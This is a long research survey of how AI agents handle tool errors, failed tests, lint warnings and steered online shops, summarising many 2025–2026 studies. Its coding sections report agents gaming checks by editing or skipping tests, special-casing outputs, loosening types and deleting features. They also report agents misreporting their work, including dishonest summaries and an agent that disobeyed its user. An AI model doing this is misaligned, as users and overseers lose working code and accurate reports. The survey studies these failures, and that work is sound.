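| Qwen3-32B, unchanged | 50% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Both, new turn | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |

With the new turn, the agent reported the barrier in all 12 runs. The percentages for the unchanged version are too high, because a keyword search decided what counted as a report. The search counted seven of 12 runs. Woo and colleagues read those seven final messages, and only three were clear reports. Of the other four, one included a claim that the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two came from runs where the agent reported the error but left an invented file behind.

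One accurate sentence at the right moment can prevent an invented result, at least in these six tasks. The guidance explicitly asked the agent to tell the user, so the test does not show that a change of position alone makes agents more honest. The benefit was less consistent when the service failed twice and then recovered. Qwen3-32B passed the tests in every run with the new turn and in half without it, while Qwen3-8B passed in 33% of runs with it and 50% without it.

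Restating an error message in a new turn under the user's role could also create a security problem. The message can contain instructions planted by an attacker, and the user's role may give them more authority. Woo and colleagues did not test this.

### The wording of the error

All 13 models in the delivery study are open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so closed frontier models may react differently to placement. Most of the scenarios were synthetic. Every run used greedy decoding, which always produces the same reply to the same conversation. Random sampling therefore can't explain the differences between replies, but the effects may be larger or smaller in the many deployed agents that use it.

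Agents react to the wording of error messages. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. They replayed tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and continued from the same state with different error texts. The agents had only the task's tools, with no terminal, browser or clock.

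| Fault | Error text | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | Cause only | 82% |
| Expired login | Cause and a terminal command to run | 45% |
| Expired login | Cause and the name of the login tool | 84% |
| Rate limit | "Operation failed." | 59% |
| Rate limit | Cause only | 5% |
| Rate limit | Cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Rate limit | Cause and the call to repeat after a few seconds | 88% |

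The terminal command lowered the recovery rate most for GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the newest generation, from 75% to 6%. The model had a login tool and had used the right credentials earlier in the conversation. In most of the runs where it failed to recover, it left the login to the user. This was honest, but the user had to do what the agent could have done in two calls. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally, which fits the results but is hard to establish from five models.

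The rate-limit results should be read more charitably. An agent without a clock cannot wait, so it is reasonable for it to stop after "Wait before retrying." The simulated service would have accepted an immediate retry, but the agent had no way to know that. The vague message probably led to more recoveries because it gave the agent no reason not to retry.

Wording mattered much less when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a number in the wrong format. In those cases, every wording led to a recovery rate within four points of the rate for "Operation failed," presumably because the agent could see what it had done wrong.

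Error messages that list the available options can help a great deal when the agent must choose another action. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two open models play text games in which a checker rejected invalid moves. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the rejected value and the permitted alternatives raised success by 42 and 44 points over raw error messages. Most of the gain came from listing the alternatives, and feedback in plain prose worked about as well as structured data. Lv and colleagues similarly found that a trained model did far better when the error named a substitute tool.

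Some evidence on placement also comes from closed models, although it concerns faulty reasoning instead of failed tools. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and repeated it word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 settings, the best of these placements significantly raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that changed. Their final answers did not improve, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The explicit correction is still useful to a user who needs to know what went wrong.

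### Whether a failure should stay in the history

In *Feedback That Backfires*, showing very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) a record of a failed call raised the probability that they would repeat it from 0.06 to 0.54, measured over four candidate calls. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error. The models were largely copying text already in their context, and rewriting the error message or adding an instruction not to repeat the call did not reliably reduce the copying.

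In free runs with a model of half a billion parameters, deleting the failure from the context raised exact repeats from 31% to 80% of failed actions. With greedy decoding, a model given the same context again makes the same mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect in the first measurement, because this kept the diagnosis without leaving the text for the model to copy.

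Larger models seem closer to the simple theory. When Woo and colleagues repeated the measurement on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a record of failure usually made a model less likely to make the same call again, but it had the opposite effect in about 12% of cases. Reluctance to repeat a call is useful after a fixable error, but it works against the user after a transient one, when the model should repeat the call.

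Failures in the history can also harm later steps. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a task as *T* calls that must all succeed. Each call has probability *ε*₀ of failing on a fresh attempt and a higher probability *ε*₁ after a failed attempt, so the chance of completing the task drops from (1 − *ε*₀)ᵀ to (1 − *ε*₁)ᵀ. *Feedback That Backfires* reports that *ε*₁ was 7.1 times *ε*₀ in data from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. For a task of ten calls that each fail 2% of the time on a fresh attempt, that increase would cut the chance of success from 82% to 22%. The ratio alone does not show that the earlier failure caused the later ones, because a second attempt at a hard task is likely to fail too.

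In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by inserting failed actions into otherwise identical runs of Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks. The failed actions changed nothing in the environment, but they lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length did. Deleting one real failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, though some of the improvement may come from the shorter context.

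Wang and colleagues also rewarded models during training for making calls that ran without an error. On the household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 41% of the time with this reward, compared with 31% when trained on the outcome alone. Most of the failures were the agent's own invalid actions, not outages, so the result doesn't settle whether such a reward would also make a model avoid a good tool that sometimes fails.

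Deleting a failure from an agent's history is riskier when the failed action had an effect. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over planning tasks in which an earlier agent had entered a wrong value. A truthful note about the mistake raised the share of remaining entries they got right from 51%, with a neutral note, to 66%. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the earlier agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The right value was visible in both cases, but the rewritten history gave no sign that anything still needed fixing.

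In another test by Pakhomov and colleagues, a database write did not take effect. Agents completed 45% of tasks when they received an error message, but 28% when they were falsely told that the write had succeeded. So a harness may be able to drop failures that changed nothing, but it should keep an accurate record of any action that may have changed something.

### When a retry can do harm

Woo and colleagues count a retry as correct after every transient error. Retrying is safe in their controlled scenarios, where the tools only read information, but not for payments or emails. Their engine cannot detect whether a call is safe to repeat, so they recommend giving retry advice only for calls that are.

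In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues treat a retry as justified only if an idempotency key guarantees that the repeated request has no second effect, or reliable evidence shows that the first request ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A search that finds no payment is not enough, because the payment may still go through. A retry that meets neither condition is a mistake by this standard, even if it turns out well.

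In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions, using 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, publishing and similar work. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again before the first one arrived.

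Better checking cannot remove the risk of duplicates, because the agent cannot tell a slow request from one that never ran until the slow one arrives. To finish the task, the agent has to resend a request that never ran, so it will also resend one that is merely slow. Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on the delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a limit of one hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

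When the harness retried automatically, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated actions before any sign of failure reached the model. Idempotency keys were the most effective remedy. When every service accepted them, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, since agents usually attached a key without being asked. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so the user often has no warning of the duplicates.

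Agents were sometimes safer when they couldn't check their actions. In Li's experiment, frontier models duplicated 13% of actions they had no way to check, compared with 28 to 31% of those they could check but had no key for. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator. A reassuring message could make agents less safe. With a message that a safeguard would check before any identical retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of runs with a slow request, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

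## Coding agents facing failed tests, failed checks and warnings

Coding agents frequently encounter errors and warnings because programmers rely on software to check their work. These agents can edit many of the checks, and can often rewrite a test that has just failed. By contrast, an agent that books travel cannot change an airline's form, and an agent that is refused permission or blocked from a website usually cannot change the rule. A coding agent can therefore remove an error or warning without doing what the user asked, and the tools will then report success.

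### How an agent can clear a message and keep the fault

Programming tools report problems at several stages. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, stops with an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. A type checker reports places where a value may be of the wrong kind, such as text where a function needs a number. A linter warns about style and risky habits. Tests run the program on known inputs and fail if the output is wrong. Many teams run all of these automatically on every pull request (a proposed change to a shared project) and block the change until the checks pass.

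The Python code below looks up a user's email address. If no user has the given number, `find_user` returns `None` (Python's value for "nothing"), and `email_for` crashes.

```python
def find_user(user_id: int) -> User | None:
    return users.get(user_id)

def email_for(user_id: int) -> str:
    user = find_user(user_id)
    return user.email      # type checker: "None" has no attribute "email"

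def test_unknown_user():
    assert email_for(999) == ""      # fails: the program crashes
```

To repair it, the agent adds two lines before the last line of `email_for`:

```python
    if user is None:
        return ""
```

Each of these edits instead removes a message and leaves the crash in place:

```python
def find_user(user_id: int) -> Any:      # loosens the type

    return user.email  # type: ignore    # suppresses the warning

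@pytest.mark.skip                        # skips the test
def test_unknown_user():
```

An agent that skips the test and makes either of the other two edits gets a clean report from every tool. Loosening the type does the most damage, because it switches off the check wherever the project uses `find_user`. Some teams now search for these edits. thai-lint, a linter designed partly for code written by AI, looks for suppression markers and skipped tests and requires a recorded reason for each suppression.

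Suppressing a warning is sometimes correct, since checkers raise false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether each warning is genuine, then fixes the genuine ones and suppresses the rest. Its prompt recommends suppressing with a comment that covers a single line rather than an annotation that can cover a whole class, because the annotation may hide warnings about code added later. A reviewer who sees only the suppression marker can't tell whether the agent made a sensible judgement or took a shortcut, because that depends on whether the warning was right.

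### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this ambiguity by writing tests that no correct program can pass. They started from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained puzzles, and SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in large projects. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

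- In the one-off version, it changed a single expected value, so that a test might require 7 not to be a prime number.
- In the conflicting version, it added a test that contradicts an existing one, so that the same function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

This produced 103 puzzles and 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. The agents could read and edit the tests and received feedback on failed submissions. They were told to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. In this report's terms, the failing test was an unrecoverable error. Zhong and colleagues counted every passing run as cheating.

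On one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and o3 in 39%. The models cheated far less on the puzzles, where GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was 2.9%.

The agents cheated in four ways: they edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required, kept a hidden count of calls so that the same input could give different outputs, or redefined what "equal" means. In one run, a test required an error code to match two different strings, and GPT-5 created a type of object that compares as equal to any string. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

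Some of this "cheating" did little harm to the user's goal. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a test by reversing a wrong assertion and explained why in a comment. It disobeyed a direct instruction not to touch the tests, but the program still did what the specification required. We don't know how many of the edits were like this. GPT-5's universal equality, by contrast, leaves a new fault in the program itself.

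Other runs were harder to judge from the record. One task asked for a fix to stop a database tool from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility. A separate model monitoring for cheating accepted the excuse. Such monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating runs on SWE-bench tasks.

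### Giving the agent a way to stop

The wording of the instructions greatly affected cheating on the puzzles. With conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strict one. The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so an agent that favoured the tests was resolving a contradiction in its instructions. On SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

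One reason may be that agents had no good way to obey the prompt's instruction to stop, because the harness made them continue for a fixed number of turns and kept returning messages about failed tests. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention" when they found an error in the task. With conflicting tests, this lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original benchmark. The change helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The new instruction also reminded agents that a task might contain errors, so the option to end the run may not explain the whole drop.

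Repeated failure messages seem to have made cheating slightly more common. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. More submissions also give a shortcut more chances to work, so the effect of failure on the models' choices does not explain the whole 5-point increase. Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so they did not cheat mainly because the programming was too hard for them.

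Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also completed fewer tasks honestly.

An agent given a task it can't complete as asked can end up weakening a check. Balić's post-mortem, *AI Agent Reasoning Failures* (2025), describes a Claude Code session on a blog whose build checked every post for a title, description, date and tags. The user wanted to keep one file in the blog folder without any of these fields and still have the build pass, which Balić says the site's software made impossible. The agent moved the file, renamed it and tried to add the fields, all against the user's instructions. It finally made the fields optional for every post, then reported "Strict validation maintained for actual blog posts." This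 is one user's account of one session, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

### Weakened checks in published code

In ImpossibleBench, agents have no honest way to pass the tests, which is unusual in real projects. Studies of published code give a better idea of ordinary work, but they rarely record which messages the agent saw before it made a change.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks. Agents added the keyword `any`, which switches off the checks for a value, an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used more assertions that exempt a value from checking.

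Lee and colleagues conclude that agents value successful compilation over sound types. Their data are compatible with this but don't establish it. They counted what was in the finished change, so they couldn't distinguish an `any` added to silence an error from one written out of habit. They also counted per pull request rather than per line, and agents used at least twice as many kinds of advanced type feature as people did, so some of the gap between agents and people may come from agents' code containing more types. Agents also varied, with Cursor adding `any` about 2.5 times for each time it removed one and GitHub Copilot removing more than it added.

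Tests can also become weaker without anyone deleting them. A mock returns a prepared answer in place of a real component, such as a payment service. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. They point out that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but are worse at checking whether components work together. However, mocks are often good practice, and a higher rate doesn't show that an agent was avoiding a failure.

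Agents do not seem to delete tests unusually often in everyday work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that pull requests involving agents more often add tests, while those written by people more often modify and delete existing ones. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected for tasks that asked for new tests. They never added a marker to skip a test, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

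### Newer models and deleted features

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested three Claude models on 25 pull requests. Two of the models were much newer than those in ImpossibleBench, which date from 2025. Each pull request added a small feature that broke at least one rule, such as a ban on console output in part of the code. In some runs, the agent was only told to review the change and fix any problems. In others, a checker sold by Wynter's company reported each violation it found, with its location and a goal for the repair. The checker's full version also reported when the agent had deleted a file that the pull request had added.

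The table gives the share of 125 runs in which the agent repaired the code and the share in which it cleared the violation by removing the feature. A repair means that the violation was gone, the code compiled and the feature remained.

| Model | Working alone: repaired | Removed | Violations reported: repaired | Removed | Violations and deletions reported: repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
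| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 10% | 54% | 15% | 69% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 25% | 70% | 23% | 90% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 35% | 85% | 14% | 93% | 0% |

Deleting the new file is the quickest way to satisfy a rule, and Fable 5.1, the largest model, did this most often when working alone. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to take drastic action, but did not test this. Fable 5.1 did not need an error message to prompt the deletion, as it also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests that contained no defect.

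Reporting the violations did not generally lead to more deletions. Compared with when the agents worked alone, the deletion rate was 22 points lower for Fable 5.1, about the same for Sonnet 5.5, and 5 points higher for Haiku 4.5. The agents' instructions also differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of these changes.

Reporting the deletions helped all three models keep the feature. This also adds friction, but to the shortcut rather than the intended action. It increased the average cost of a run by 13 to 42%. In an earlier study by Wynter with the same checker, agents needed approval to delete a file, but nobody was present to give it, and they repaired 91 to 100% of the changes. Wynter thinks the approval step may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

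Agents could still satisfy the checker without doing the job. In two of the Python pull requests, some agents kept the new file but deleted the validation code that was the file's purpose. In another case, a change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. This led Haiku 4.5 to fix only that call in four of five runs, although it had repaired the whole defect in all five runs when working alone.

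OpenAI's models have continued to exploit tests as well. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, or over 270 hours if it counts as success. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that the model's cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any publicly tested model. The cheating included exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions, which an agent may do without first meeting an error. METR warns that prompts and task wording can influence cheating rates.

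Honesty about failed tests has improved in at least one model family. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of an Anthropic system card describes a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 4.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. However, when AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models about their attempts to cheat, they did not always admit to them, and in fewer than half of cases did they call the behaviour wrong. Some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

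### Training that rewards passing checks

Training is a likely cause of these shortcuts. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model typically earns a reward when the tests pass. If the tests are incomplete or the model can edit them, it can earn the reward without solving the task, and training then strengthens the behavior that earned the reward.

If this explanation is right, agents should take more shortcuts in settings that resemble their training. In ImpossibleBench, most models cheated more when they had a full set of tools than in a simpler harness. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers trained the models mostly with such tools, but better tools also make shortcuts easier.

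Agents are also likely to focus more on passing visible tests than on the purpose behind them. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library. When they could run the tests, they passed them with code in a throwaway demo and either left the library unused or never wrote it. Hiding the tests did not solve the problem, because the agents then built too little of the library.

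According to Digital Applied's summary, about 24% of Anthropic's training episodes in coding environments with easily exploited graders contained signs that the model knew it was being graded but didn't say so, and 6% were actively exploitative. None of this evidence shows that the reward caused the behavior. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, rewarding only one for passing visible tests, and then giving both an impossible task.

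### The "desperate" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for a cause inside the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

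This left a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which the researchers call an emotion vector. They can measure how active a vector is at any point in a run. They can also add it to the model's activations or subtract it, a technique called steering, to see whether the model behaves differently.

Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes coding tasks with requirements that the model could not meet honestly. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Activity of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a fast solution that worked only for such lists. The vector's activity fell when the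 tests passed.

Across a set of similar tasks, using steering to strengthen the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. Weakening "calm" increased cheating as much as strengthening "desperate" did, but it also produced outbursts in the model's text such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" sometimes left the reasoning composed and methodical, so a person reading only the trajectory would have seen no sign of the change.

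This is the best evidence here that repeated failure can push a model towards a shortcut, because the researchers changed the internal pattern directly. But steering is artificial, and it does not show how much cheating in normal use comes from this pattern. The results also come from a single model. In the same research, Anthropic says it used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test whether the model would resort to blackmail, but it does not mention using that version for the coding tasks.

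The experiments do not show that the model feels desperate, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings do not imply any subjective experience. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including other people's emotions. For example, the "desperate" vector also became active when the model read anxious emails from a fictional executive.

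The explanation fits the one about training. According to Anthropic, models learn these patterns from human writing, and later training affects how strongly the patterns activate. Anthropic suggests teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation, and monitoring the vector as an early warning.

### Warnings that change a plan

A warning can also steer an agent back to the right action. Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026), a post for developers, describes agents that had to upgrade a project built on the company's SharePoint Framework. The agents usually just changed the version numbers in `package.json`, but the upgrade also requires changing other files and going through intermediate versions. The documentation recommended a command-line tool that could do the whole job.

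When the recommendation was a tip, one of five runs used the tool. After Microsoft added a warning next to the recommendation that updating `package.json` alone would cause the build to fail, all five runs used it. If the two messages worked equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

Microsoft's explanation is that an agent forms a plan before it reads the documentation and treats a tip as optional, whereas a specific warning gives it a reason to drop the plan. Microsoft advises documentation writers to name the plan that will fail, say what will go wrong and give the alternative immediately after. It also claims that vague warnings change nothing, but gives no figures to support this. It recommends using specific warnings sparingly, since agents may learn to ignore them if they are everywhere.

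The warning worked by giving the agents true and useful information about their plan, so changing the plan was sensible. A false warning in the same form might be just as persuasive.

### Notices after repeated errors

A harness can respond to an agent's mistake as it happens, whereas documentation has to anticipate it. The main experiment in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (November 2026) tested ToolPulse, software that watches a coding agent and inserts a notice when the agent seems stuck. Three models each attempted 90 bug fixes in Python, C++ and Java, once without help and once with each of four kinds of notice, for 1,350 runs in total.

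One trigger for a notice was a repeated failure, in which a tool returned the same error twice and the agent had changed nothing in between. This happened 154 times in the runs with notices. A language model used to judge the records classed the agent as in difficulty in 110 of these cases, and in 100 of those the agent then made a real correction. Most of the other cases were false alarms. Programmers often cause an error deliberately to confirm a bug before fixing it, and a notice at that point only interrupts useful work.

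The notices may not have caused all 100 corrections, because there is no matching figure for agents that ran without them. In the pilot study, one model running without notices repeated an identical call on three occasions, and each time it moved on by itself at the next step. The researchers therefore made ToolPulse wait for a third identical call before inserting a notice.

The table gives the share of valid triggers that led to a real correction, first for all five kinds of difficulty that ToolPulse detected during a run and then for repeated failures alone. The last column gives the number of successful repairs out of 270.

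| Notice | All difficulties | Repeated failures | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not measured | not measured | 101 |
| Short reminder of the problem | 68% | 87% | 105 |
| Reminder with fixed advice | 59% | 92% | 104 |
| Reminder and tool result in a structured format | 53% | 96% | 99 |
| Advice written by another model | 56% | 89% | 103 |

Short reminders worked best overall but had no advantage after repeated failures, where results differed by only a few cases. Fixed advice seemed more useful when the remedy was obvious. When an agent tried to edit a file it had not read, advice to read it first led to a correction in 11 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 for a reminder alone.

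Agents fixed about the same number of bugs with any kind of notice as without one. An agent that stops repeating a failed command still has to find the bug, and a notice about the agent's behaviour contains little information about that.

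## Shopping and browser agents when the better choice takes more steps

An online shop can make the right product hard to reach even when no call fails and no warning appears. The best match may be on a later page, or its full price may appear only after another click. An agent that settles for one that is easier to reach still gets a valid order confirmation, so the substitution can leave even less trace than a skipped test.

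The terms for such designs come from research on people. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that shifts people's choices, without removing an option or noticeably changing its cost, and it must be easy to avoid. The term comes from a 2008 book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites automatic enrolment in US retirement plans, which raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. Sludge is friction that makes a choice harder to carry out, as when a subscription takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. In research on dark patterns, which are manipulative interface designs, the usual term is obstruction. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) uses a definition that includes making an interaction "more difficult than it inherently needs to be".

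### A shop with exactly one best product

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) introduces nine simulated marketplaces that closely resemble real platforms for services such as general shopping, lodging, food delivery and freelance work. Each of the 52 standard tasks has firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one of about 70 products meets every requirement and is also best on every preference. The intended action is therefore unambiguous, which is rare in studies of shopping agents.

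Every marketplace has a neutral version and a steered version with the same products, prices and facts. The steered version uses eight common commercial techniques to favour six products chosen at random from those that are not the best. All its information is true, and the agent can find everything it needs before paying. The choice shift is the difference between the agent's choices in the two versions.

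Five models from different families ran in Browser Use, an open-source harness that gives the agent a screenshot and a text list of the page's interactive elements. They bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered runs, a choice shift of −61.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust of the five, fell from 91.0% to 53.8% at its low reasoning setting.

The agents bought one of the six favoured products in 1.3% of neutral runs and 62.8% of steered runs. With steering, this share ranged from 33% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92% for Grok 4.3. Most of the lost purchases therefore went to the products the marketplace was steering agents toward, so confusion from busier pages doesn't fully explain the losses.

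### How much of the effect is friction

Friction, one of the eight techniques, adds steps to some actions, such as reaching a product that the marketplace does not favour or undoing a default selection. Li, Epperson and colleagues measured it separately by switching on one technique at a time in 20 general-retail tasks and running GPT-5.6 Sol, again at low reasoning, three times on each.

| Technique switched on | What the agent meets | Bought the best product | Choice shift, in points |
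|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neutral shop | 100% | 0 |
| Sponsored placement | Favoured products in labelled slots near the top | 63% | −36.7 |
| Preferential ranking | Favoured products first in the default order | 75% | −25.0 |
| Drip pricing | Part of the price only on the product page | 83% | −16.7 |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselected or highlighted add-ons and upgrades | 90% | −10.0 |
| Promotional framing | Discount badges and reference prices | 93% | −6.7 |
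| Friction and obstruction | Extra steps for some choices and corrections | 95% | −5.0 |
| Trust signals | Badges and more prominent ratings | 97% | −3.3 |
| Scarcity and social proof | Low-stock and popularity labels | 98% | −1.7 |
| All eight | Everything above | 52% | −48.3 |

Friction alone reduced purchases by three out of 60. If it had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The test also used only the most robust model, and less robust models might give up more easily. No run used every technique except friction, so we don't know how much friction adds when the shop is also promoting an alternative. The drops from the techniques tested separately add up to 105 points, more than twice the drop when they were combined, so their effects overlap heavily.

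Some of the friction also falls outside the friction row. Preferential ranking pushes the best product further down the list, and drip pricing puts a decisive fact behind another click. Both add steps to the intended action, but they also change which products look attractive at first. The large drops in those rows could come from the extra steps or from the change in how the products look.

### Stopping on page 1 of 88

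The hard version of the benchmark helps separate the two. Each of its five tasks has 2,112 products, shown 24 to a page on 88 pages. The best product is never on the first page of the default order, so the agent must page through, filter or sort the results to find it. GPT-5.6 Sol, now at high reasoning, bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered runs. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a worse product that still met the requirements.

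The agent likely stopped early because the first page was full of promoted, acceptable products. Distance alone can't explain this, because the agent usually went beyond the first page when the shop was neutral. Steering may have pushed the best product further back, but the agent still had filters and sorting tools. Extra steps seem to matter most when the agent can already see a good enough option.

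A smaller experiment supports this. Li, Epperson and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. When the product was in its normal position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they opened its page in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Agents had usually reached the product even before the move, so the slot mainly changed how they judged it.

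The researchers also found that agents invented priorities between equally important preferences. When a request listed two, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the inspected product that was best on the first one in 45 of 50 runs. When the order was reversed, it still favored the first one listed in 41 of 50. Agents also bought products before establishing the facts. With drip pricing alone, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the product with the misleadingly low initial price in 35 of 60 runs.

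The proposed remedy makes two additions to the harness. Before browsing, the model writes down the requirements, the preferences and only the priorities the user stated, and this list stays fixed. Before buying, the model can call a verification tool, which requires evidence that the search covered the available products and that no missing fact could change the choice.

| Test | Original harness | Advice in the prompt | Modified harness |
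|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, standard retail tasks | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hard tasks | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The prompt gave the agents much the same advice and made them work nearly as long (2.2 times the original runtime, compared with 2.6 times for the modified harness), so extra effort accounts for only part of the gain. On the hard tasks, agents reached 66.7% with the verification tool alone and 6.7% with the written list alone. These figures come from only 15 runs each, but the differences are large.

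The remedy depends on a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the modified harness, and 22.9% after training on examples of the same procedure. The remedy also suits this benchmark especially well, because the shop's products can be counted and a search can therefore be proved complete. Li, Epperson and colleagues present it as a test of their diagnosis, not as a general defence.

### Cues that add no steps

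In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether promotion changes an agent's judgement when both products are equally easy to buy. They opened two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked the agent to put the better product in the cart. Their software altered the pages before the agent read them, for instance by adding the line "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials, using 50 pairs of products, ten such lines and 17 models.

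A higher customer rating raised the chance that an agent chose a product by 21 to 81 percentage points in 15 of the 17 models. Among 30 people who saw the same pairs, the effect was 5 points and not statistically significant. The added lines raised the chance by up to 37 points, compared with 10 for people. When ratings and prices were equal, the lines had effects of up to 62 points. GPT-4.1 Nano was mostly unaffected and chose whichever product it saw first.

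Many of these large shifts in choice may be harmless. The user in these trials had stated no preferences, so it was sensible to choose by higher rating or lower price. When two products have the same rating and price, a review site's recommendation is a reasonable tiebreaker. In a follow-up test, adding a sentence saying that the user did not trust experts nearly eliminated the effect of expert recommendations. The agents may have been using the cues to fill a gap in their instructions. This justification is weaker for the simulated marketplaces, where the request determined the best product.

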